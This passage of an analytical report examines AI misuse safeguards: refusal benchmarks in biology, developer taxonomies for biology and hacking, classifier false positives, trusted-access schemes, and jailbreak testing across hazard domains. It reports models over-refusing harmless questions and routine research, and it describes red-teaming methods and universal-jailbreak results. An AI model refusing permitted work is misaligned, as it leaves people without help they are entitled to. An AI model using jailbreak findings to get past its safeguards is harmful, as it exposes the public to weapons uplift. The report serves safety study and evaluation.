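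SecureBio separately tagged prompts about select agents so that a developer can keep extra restrictions on those agents even for verified scientists. The tags also give a rough measure of how much an agent list would catch on its own. In the middle tier, 92 of the 149 prompts carry the tag, compared with only 82 of 249 in the most dangerous tier. A filter based only on such a list would therefore miss about two thirds of the material SecureBio most wants to block, while catching much of what it wants scientists to have.

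Marshall and colleagues ran the prompts on 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Three smaller models voted on whether each answer gave the user the substance of what they asked for. A model's score on the first two tiers is the share of prompts it refused, and its score on the third is the share it answered.

Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and GPT-oss 120B, also from OpenAI, refused 47.1%, the highest score among models with downloadable weights. Most models answered more than 98% of the prompts in the harmless tier. The main exceptions were the models with the highest refusal scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their mistakes were mostly on themes close to the boundary. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to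 refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, argues that defining the boundary more clearly could reduce this trade-off. That seems likely for errors near the boundary, but not for cases where experts disagree.

Comparing two older Claude models suggests where the refusals come from. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, but only Opus 4 had the ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to the ASL-3 protections, though the models differ in other ways. If they are right, ordinary refusal training alone failed to block most of the dangerous prompts.

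One theme in the most dangerous tier accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four top-scoring models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A model could therefore score above 90% overall while refusing few of the prompts on one subject.

The refusal score combines two tiers that call for different treatment. A model that refused everything in the most dangerous tier and answered everything in the middle one, as SecureBio recommends for a verified scientist, would score 249 out of 398, or 63%. A model that blocked material at random could get the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a developer enforces a different boundary consistently or the same boundary unreliably.

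BioTIER also counts only whether a model answered, so an answer that is wrong or too vague to use counts the same as an excellent one. The prompts are all single questions in English with no attempt at a jailbreak, so BioTIER measures coverage, not robustness. Developers can request access to the prompts and could train on them, though SecureBio has withheld some to detect this. The scores also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues reran four models in July 2026, the scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points.

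A second benchmark from the same month shows worse results for harmless work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents on longer research tasks, 61 of them routine and 46 with a concealed hazard. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, agents asked to carry out the tasks refused between 7% and 74% of the routine ones and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Models refused legitimate research more often than constructed threats. This is consistent with BioTIER, where the dangerous prompts mostly ask openly for dangerous things. When the hazard is hidden, a model that judges requests by how they look will tend to refuse an honest scientist who names a pathogen while helping someone who avoids naming one.

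### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's biology taxonomy looks much like BioTIER at first. OpenAI describes three main categories:

- "Biological weaponization" is help with malign work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- "High risk dual use biology" is any help that gives a real advantage in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent. OpenAI says outright that this includes work on vaccines and medicines.
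- "Low risk dual use biology" is general explanation that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics. Ordinary users could still get high-level answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, but still no help with weaponization.

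The two schemes differ in where the top category begins. BioTIER's most dangerous tier includes some subjects that scientists study for good reasons, such as whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic. SecureBio would withhold these from almost everyone. OpenAI reserves its top category for work with hardly any legitimate use, so the same subjects would seem to fall into its middle category, where a vetted scientist could get help. The same scientist could therefore be helped under one policy and refused under the other, even though both organisations could describe their policy as blocking weapons and restricting dual-use research.

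### Hacking, where the steps are the same

Cybersecurity requests are harder to sort because defenders do much of what attackers do. An organisation pays a penetration tester to break into its systems and report the weak points. The tester looks for a flaw, writes code to exploit it and gets in, as a criminal would. The difference is that the tester has permission, which usually doesn't appear in the request.

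OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, again uses three categories. Low-risk dual use covers educational and plainly legitimate security work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and automated searches for vulnerabilities, as long as nobody steals data or causes damage. Harmful actions cover unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems. OpenAI's most serious category for hacking therefore depends a good deal on who owns the targeted system, whereas its equivalent for biology depends mainly on what the user wants to know.

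OpenAI also concluded that it could judge the most serious cyber risk better from whole campaigns than from single actions, so it put more weight on the account than on the individual request. By default, any logged-in user could use the high-risk capabilities, with monitoring, and frequent users had to verify their identity. The document isn't entirely consistent about this, because elsewhere it describes a model trained to withhold high-risk information and give the most helpful safe answer instead.

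The line has since moved. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code and patches flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is real. A small group of testers got broader access, which OpenAI planned to extend through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

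Anthropic's cyber rules have similarly become more detailed. In summer 2026, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described two blocked categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, were blocked by default, but defenders could apply for an exemption. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had split that exemption into three levels. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The second covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, for at most 75 people in an organisation. The third covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for at most 25 people. Anthropic reviews applications for this third level with the US government.

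The applications provide information about authorization that the request leaves out. An in-house team that wants the second level must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can't easily check this for every test, but it has a name and a promise, which is more than a classifier could get from the text of the request.

| Scheme | Open to everyone | Open after checks | Closed |
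|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, July 2025 | General explanations | Detailed help with dual-use work (planned) | Weaponization |
| OpenAI, hacking, early 2026 | Low-risk work, and occasional high-risk work for logged-in users | Frequent high-risk work | Harmful actions on other people's systems |
| Anthropic, hacking, October 2026 | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Malware analysis, penetration tests and exploit development, depending on the level | Extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and some other acts |

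Work in the middle column can be blocked without being forbidden. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. For example, a vaccine researcher or penetration tester may be doing acceptable work that the company won't support until it knows who they are.

### What developers keep secret

No developer publishes its whole taxonomy. A full list of blocked topics would show attackers which steps experts consider most important, and a precise description of the boundary would help them phrase requests that stay just inside it. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid making misuse more likely. OpenAI published a summary of an internal report; the full report contains information potentially useful to attackers.

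Researchers outside the companies also withhold details. SecureBio lists BioTIER's themes but doesn't say which ones nearly every model failed to protect. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes one pair of example tasks and restricts access to the full set of 107.

Secrecy about the rules makes it hard for outside reviewers to interpret what they find. If a reviewer gets a detailed answer to a worrying question, they can't tell whether the safeguard failed or the developer decided to allow that content. Reviewers also can't calculate coverage against the developer's own definition, because they don't know what it includes. They can write their own questions, as FAR.AI and SecureBio did, but then a low score may show only that they and the developer disagree about what to block. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that experts on chemical and biological weapons are scarce and that information about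 the risks may be closely guarded, so few people could do this work even with full access.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the text of its policy and its monitor's private reasoning. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI said that the extra information made vulnerabilities easier to find than they would be for malicious users. This suggests that reviewers without the policy text miss real problems, but also that publishing the text would help attackers.

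Developers can publish some detail without publishing everything. OpenAI's three definitions take up a few lines, and they were enough to show that the place of toxins in its scheme is unclear. In its account of its first constitution, Anthropic named three kinds of use but didn't say what any of them included, so nobody outside the company could have raised the same question.

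## What does a wide boundary cost, and what does a narrow one leave open?

A classifier with a wide boundary stops more dangerous requests than a narrow one, but it also blocks more honest people. Narrowing the boundary leaves more dangerous requests for refusal training and later monitoring to handle. In May 2025, Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers blocked a small set of requests about biological weapons. About a year later, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked, then spent the summer narrowing the block.

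### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards for a small group of vetted customers. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request in a blocked area, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user sees a notice. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, and it answered most requests about biology and chemistry.

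Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow boundary because it had become more worried about well-funded attackers who want help with risky biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task. Gene therapies use such viruses to carry genes into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier that flags questions about weapons would probably miss a request for this kind of prediction, because it looks like ordinary medical research.

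Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. But most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so this average across all users shows little about the people who work in those fields. Outside testers found higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new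 AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

### The safety margin and the August revision

In August 2026, Anthropic explained the boundary with a diagram that runs from clearly harmless requests to clearly harmful ones. The classifier is meant to block harmful and dual-use requests. It also blocks nearby requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A margin helps because attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research and no classifier can follow the boundary exactly. At launch, the margin was wide enough to include requests that were almost certainly harmless.

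Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which moved the boundary closer to the dual-use requests. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses more. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but these now went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

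Anthropic has described the 85% figure inconsistently. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, most fallbacks at launch must have affected people asking everyday questions, since research requests stayed blocked. If the September description is right, the figure doesn't show how much biology Fable 5 still blocks overall.

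### Who bore the cost

For the first two months, the safeguards hindered anyone who asked Fable 5 about biology, including patients and students. After August, they mainly hindered professional biologists and drug developers. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made the company's own protein designers about ten times faster at parts of drug design, but most outside scientists couldn't get that help. In late August, Anthropic offered academic laboratories cheaper subscriptions but still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models.

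The block can also affect people outside biology. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user has never opened could trigger a fallback. The original request stays in the conversation, so switching back to Fable 5 may trigger another fallback.

How much a biologist loses depends on how far the fallback model lags behind. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a version released in November 2026, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. If Opus 5.5 answered the blocked requests, a scientist would lose little on this task, but so would an attacker. Protection would then depend mostly on the Opus models' own safeguards.

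Whether launching with the wide boundary was a good decision depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had delayed the model, biologists would still have used an Opus model, and everyone else would have had to wait too. Biologists lost a lot compared with a launch behind the old narrow classifier, but Anthropic had a good reason to reject that option because it believed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

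### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people when attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the classifier flags 99% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

The classifier then catches 99 malicious conversations and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, or 99,999, so about 0.1% of its flags are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of conversations that are malicious, *t* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate.

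| False-positive rate | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, missed | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.001% | 99 | 1 | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold keeps 90,000 harmless conversations from being flagged. It also makes human review more practical, since at ten minutes per flag the work falls from about 16,700 hours to about 1,700. But the classifier still misses one malicious conversation, and 99% of the conversations it flags are still harmless. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 100,000.

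A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it, which favours sending the request to another model over banning the account. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge for those its hacking classifier blocks at that stage because, it says, false positives are rarer in biology. The biology charge still looks harsh, because nearly everyone who pays it is innocent if attackers are anywhere near as rare as in the example.

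The table also assumes that the classifier catches just as many attackers after the false-positive rate falls. A developer can always reduce false positives by making a classifier less sensitive, but it then catches fewer attackers. Avoiding that loss requires a better classifier. Anthropic said that its revised classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't publish the catch rates before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the revision reduced protection, or by how much.

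The definition of a false positive also varies. In August, Anthropic counted harmless requests that fall inside the safety margin as false positives. In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and said it had deliberately widened the margin for hacking. Under the second definition, a developer could block a great deal of harmless work and report no false positives. A vaccine researcher's virology question that goes to Opus 5 isn't a false positive under either definition, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use work.

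### Trusted access

Trusted access programmes offer a way to avoid the trade-off by loosening the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A virologist and an attacker may type the same question, but only the virologist is likely to have an employer who will vouch for the work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for professionals in biology and drug development. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers. By September it had settled on a more cautious plan, in which participants get a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, and all of its other safeguards, such as those against hacking, stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, and at first admitted only organisations in the United States. By November, life scientists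 could apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it vets applicants, but doesn't list the criteria in its announcements.

When Anthropic offered grants for research on rare diseases, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company limits access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI also admits there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

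For hacking, OpenAI's scheme is Daybreak Blue, which gives cyber defenders more of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't specify what a defender must show to join, but its results on writing working exploits give an idea of how much the scheme loosens, since they reflect Daybreak Blue access and not the default settings. In these tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. The ability that lets a defender prove a flaw is serious can also help a thief break in.

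Each programme therefore creates a group of accounts worth stealing. An attacker can lie on the application, take over a vetted user's account, or work at a vetted laboratory. An insider may also have the training and equipment that a novice lacks, which could make the model's help more useful.

Suppose, in the invented example, that vetted users have 1 million of the 10 million conversations and the developer stops blocking any of these. At a 1% false-positive rate, this spares about 10,000 harmless conversations. But if just one of the 100 malicious conversations comes from a vetted account, the number that get through doubles from about one to about two, even though the vetting is very good and admits only one malicious conversation in a million. In practice, Anthropic's programme keeps some biology safeguards, which should lower the risk.

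Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. But some members of its Cyber Verification Program, the equivalent scheme for hacking, can keep agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data. A planned system will run automated checks on data that stays on the customer's servers, and the customer will do any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but an insider who misuses the model is more likely to go unnoticed if colleagues do the reviewing.

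Vetting also leaves out some honest people. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have a good purpose but no institution that a developer can check, so the wide boundary still applies to them in full.

### What a narrow boundary leaves to refusal training

A narrow boundary avoids most of these problems. Anthropic (2025) described its original ASL-3 measures as "narrowly focused". Companies such as Benchling were then already using Claude to help researchers organise data and ask better questions. Few of their requests would have resembled the weapons work that a narrow classifier was meant to detect, so Anthropic had less need for a large vetting programme.

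But a classifier for biological weapons doesn't cover requests about other weapons, such as the poison-gas request in May 2025, or biology that doesn't look like weapons work, such as the virus-shell task. Protection in those cases depends on the model's own refusals.

In the invented example, a narrow classifier might flag only 0.01% of harmless conversations, or about 1,000. Suppose it also flags only 60 of the 100 malicious ones, because the other 40 look like ordinary research. If refusal training stops half of those 40, the other 20 get through, compared with at most one under the wide boundary.

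The real share could be higher or lower than half. Claude Sonnet 4, which lacked the ASL-3 protections, answered most of the dangerous prompts in SecureBio's biology benchmark. But a model might refuse an explicit request for a nerve agent more reliably than a technical question about a virus.

### General-purpose classifiers

A developer that can't build its own classifier for each domain can download one that covers many kinds of harm. Such classifiers have very wide labels, but they may recognise little of the harm within any one domain. After the French company Mistral released one called Shieldstral, LatchBio, the company behind the *BioSecBench-Refusal* benchmark, tested six such classifiers and reported the results in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*.

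LatchBio tested classifiers on 33 tasks with a biological hazard, often a concealed one, and 40 routine research tasks from its benchmark. It put each task's data files directly into the text the classifiers read. Each classifier judged every task three times, and LatchBio used the majority verdict. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can follow a written policy, so LatchBio gave them one about biological weapons. The other four used their built-in categories.

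| Classifier | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the most accurate overall, with 58% of its verdicts correct. A classifier that never blocked anything would have scored 55%, because 40 of the 73 tasks were harmless. Shieldstral did worse than guessing at telling hazardous tasks from harmless ones. Given a random task of each kind, it rated the hazardous one as more dangerous only about 41% of the time.

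The classifiers seemed to react to alarming names. Five of the six blocked a routine Salmonella toolkit and a project to control malaria, and four blocked an Ebola test. Their stated reasons were often wrong too. Llama Guard 4's category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and three times on real hazards. It caught most of the real hazards under a category for code abuse, probably because the tasks contained scripts or data files, so a small change in format might make it miss them.

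Giving a classifier a policy about biology doesn't help much if it can't analyze the biology itself. Gpt-oss-safeguard shows its reasoning, which often mentioned dual use and cited the policy it had been given, but the model still classified the work as harmless in 84% of its runs on hazardous tasks. In one case, it accepted a gene-editing task as crop improvement without checking whether the genetic material matched that description.

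LatchBio wrote the questions, chose the classifiers and decided which answers were correct. The sample of 33 hazardous tasks is also small, and some of the reported figures are inconsistent. LatchBio puts Nemotron's overall score at about 28%, but the rates in the table imply about 52%. The format also put the classifiers at a disadvantage, because most of them weren't designed to read long genetic sequences. One of them, WildGuard, sometimes produced repetitive nonsense instead of a verdict.

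LatchBio tested only classifiers that read the input, without the model's own refusals or any check on its answers. The results therefore don't apply to the specialised classifiers at Anthropic or OpenAI. They also don't show how the six classifiers would handle an explicit request for help with a weapon, which should be easier to recognise than a hazard hidden in a data file.

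## Does robustness in one hazard domain carry over to another?

A strong test result for biology is evidence about chemistry only if the same protection works in both. Some layers of protection cover every hazard domain and others cover just one, so whether the result carries over depends on which layer stopped the attacks. Outside testers usually can't tell which layer did, because they see only whether the model gave a useful answer.

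### Which protections could carry over

Refusal training is the layer most likely to carry over. Attackers can disguise requests in the same ways whatever the topic, so a model that learns to recognise a disguised request about viruses may also recognise a similar one about explosives.

There is good evidence that a defence against some attacks can also work against others. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and split them in half by date. It used a language model to write variations on the attacks in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested the classifier on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of one set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Both halves came from the same exercise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would have helped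 against a different hazard.

The method of building a classifier also carries over. A developer that has built one good classifier can write a new constitution, generate new examples and train another, and its staff will already know which mistakes to avoid. The finished classifier carries over much less. If its constitution covered only biological weapons, it will catch requests about chemical weapons mainly where the two subjects overlap, as they do with toxins.

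A hypothetical example shows how the layers combine. Suppose an attack gets past a model's refusals on 80% of requests about biological weapons and 80% of requests about chemical weapons. The developer has a classifier that stops 95% of the biological requests that get past refusals, but no classifier for chemistry. The developer then improves its refusal training, and the attack gets past refusals half as often.

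| Invented case | Gets past refusals | Then gets past the classifier | Succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, old refusal training | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Chemistry, old refusal training | 80% | No classifier | 80% |
| Biology, new refusal training | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Chemistry, new refusal training | 40% | No classifier | 40% |

The classifier cuts the attack's success rate in biology to a twentieth of what it was but has no effect in chemistry, while the new refusal training halves the rate in both. So if robustness improves in only one domain between two versions of a model, the developer has probably worked on that domain specifically. If it improves in all of them, the cause could be a shared safeguard, but the developer might also have worked on each domain separately.

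### FAR.AI's comparison of five domains

Results from FAR.AI's summer 2026 tests can be compared across hazard domains because Timm and colleagues used the same attacks in each one. They started with 67 known attack components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on another 24 requests in that domain, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. Half of the requests were technical questions that had little legitimate use and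 had been reviewed by outside experts, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
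| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

These totals combine all five domains, which hides large differences between domains. For example, ten of the expert-built attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more of them overall.

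The 385 expert-built attacks that beat Grok 4.5, 77% of all the red-teamer's attacks, were therefore all outside biology. They fell within four domains (chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking), so at least one domain had 97 or more successful attacks.

If SpaceXAI had improved Grok's refusals in general, the other four domains should have improved too. It seems more likely that the company did something specific to biology, though Timm and colleagues don't give a cause. Someone who saw only the biology results would conclude that the new version was safer, even though it was no safer, and possibly less safe, in the other four.

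The fall from ten to zero is still a small change to draw conclusions from. Ten is only 2% of the expert-built attacks, and an attack counts only if it reaches 75%, so all ten could have fallen just short of that threshold on the newer model.

FAR.AI's grading also makes biology look better protected than it is. An automated evaluator judged whether each answer gave real help, and FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its judgments. They found that it had missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in hacking. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In hacking, an attack would reach 75% by working on about 85% of requests. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology, so the misses can't have been quite that even, but the threshold was effectively higher there than in hacking.

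In chemistry, the evaluator wrongly counted 7.6% of failed attacks as successes, the highest rate of any domain. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect their comparison between models. That seems right, because the error rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were similar. Comparisons between domains are less reliable. The change between the two versions of Grok is better evidence than the gap between biology and chemistry within one version, because the same evaluator graded both versions on the same biology requests.

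The outside experts also disagreed more about whether the chemistry and explosives requests were harmful, since many of the same materials and procedures have ordinary uses. A model might give in more easily to a request that could be legitimate. Every model still refused nearly all of these requests when they were undisguised, but the two weaker models often gave in under attack.

#### Weaknesses that carry over

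Weaknesses carried over between domains more readily than strengths did. Many of the expert-built jailbreaks worked in three or more domains, as we would expect if they exploited refusal training that the domains share. Some attack components raised the success rate in every domain for both of the weaker models, while others helped only in some domains. Random and expert-built attacks did best in the same domains, so which domains are weakest doesn't seem to depend much on whether experts built the attacks.

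Timm and colleagues argue that models with weak protection against biological weapons and hacking, the two areas where developers have made the most effort, are probably weak elsewhere too. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, though a company could have worked harder on a hazard that FAR.AI didn't test, such as sexual images of children. Strong protection against biological weapons and hacking doesn't imply strong protection elsewhere, because a company may have neglected other hazards.

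FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), does not clearly separate results by domain. It says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain. None of the expert-built attacks was universal in biology.

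#### The two models with no universal jailbreaks

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol provide the best evidence that robustness carries over. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any of the five domains for either model, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One of those domains, explosives, isn't on Anthropic's published list of areas where Fable 5's classifiers may intervene. Either Anthropic's refusal training resisted the explosives attacks without help from the classifiers, or the classifiers cover more than the listed areas.

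But Anthropic and OpenAI have also spent more than a year building layered defences, and may have worked on all five domains. With only four companies in the comparison, it is hard to separate the two explanations. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so its zeros apply only to fixed attacks.

Even within biology, a good result on one set of questions may not hold for another. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of undisguised, high-risk biology prompts from the BioTIER benchmark. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards before release, and some of the prompts concern research that OpenAI might mean to allow. Still, someone relying on FAR.AI's zero for biology would not expect the model to answer about a third of these prompts without a jailbreak.

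### The chemical evidence behind a biological safeguard

Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 relied partly on robustness carrying over from chemical to biological weapons, because its most extensive public test concerned chemical weapons while the classifiers it deployed covered only biological ones.

In that public challenge, only four people got past the classifiers on all eight questions. They took about 50 hours on average, and the fastest needed an estimated 33. Success on earlier questions helped little with later ones. After answering seven, each of the four still needed at least three hours of active work on the last, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. A real attacker wouldn't have this feedback on which attempts were getting closer, so the same work would probably take longer.

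The successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than a model without safeguards would give. Averaged over the eight questions, their answers scored about 70% as high on Anthropic's marking scheme. Part of this gap arose because people in the challenge moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than those from the model without safeguards.

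An earlier study supports the same method. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack another early classifier system. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the questions.

The deployed classifiers covered a different subject from those in the challenge. They were also smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that either of these changes could make the deployed system less robust than the one in the challenge. It had also found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so even an identical system might do worse on a different set of questions.

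Anthropic therefore ran the separate biology tests described earlier, in which the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of disguised harmful questions. It also collected attacks that had drawn detailed answers from a model in earlier bounty testing. Its previous system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the new one blocked 98.3%.

This last comparison is the closest link between the old evidence and the new product. It suggests that the smaller classifiers were at least as good against attacks Anthropic already knew about, but it doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new attack. Anthropic's bounty programme and other red-teaming had already found several jailbreaks that got relevant information out of the protected model. Most, but not all, of the answers were much worse than those from an unprotected model, and Anthropic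 said it had effective fixes for the vulnerabilities.

The chemical result supports the claim that Anthropic's method can produce a classifier that skilled attackers find hard to beat. Anthropic used a similar method for biology, so the result is also a good reason to expect a strong biological classifier. It doesn't justify quoting 50 hours as the time needed to defeat that classifier, because the questions, the size of the classifiers and the allowance for false positives were all different.

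The result is almost no evidence of Claude Opus 4's robustness to chemical requests, since the model had no chemical classifier. The challenge could have supported a claim about chemistry only if Anthropic had put the chemical classifiers into the product.

### Ten minutes or five hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a model for which the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but 10 minutes to find one for a different kind of misuse. The institute counted only jailbreaks that got answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

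The two figures differ by a factor of thirty, and differences between developers can't explain the gap because both come from one model. But the institute doesn't name the model or the other kind of misuse. The 10-minute figure could be for chemical weapons or for something like fraud, where a developer might reasonably accept weaker protection.

The institute also compared the biology safeguards of two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took them more than seven hours and a new method. This fortyfold increase in time shows how fast protection can improve where companies work on it, but the institute found much less progress on hazards outside biology, so the gain was not typical of AI safeguards in general.

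The UK AI Security Institute offers two explanations for why robustness differs between hazard domains. Developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category of request. Some categories also include fewer harmless requests, so developers can block more without hurting honest users.

The second explanation matters for a company that wants to extend its biological safeguards to other hazards. A lot of ordinary work in cybersecurity and chemistry looks like misuse, so the same effort may produce a weaker safeguard there. Anthropic's chemical challenge doesn't rule this out, because its classifiers were allowed a higher rate of false positives than the product was.

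The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better across domains, even though they should be better at working out what a disguised request means. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, which covered several kinds of malicious request. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. If so, greater capability alone is unlikely to make a neglected domain safe.

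### Hacking, the second domain to get heavy protection

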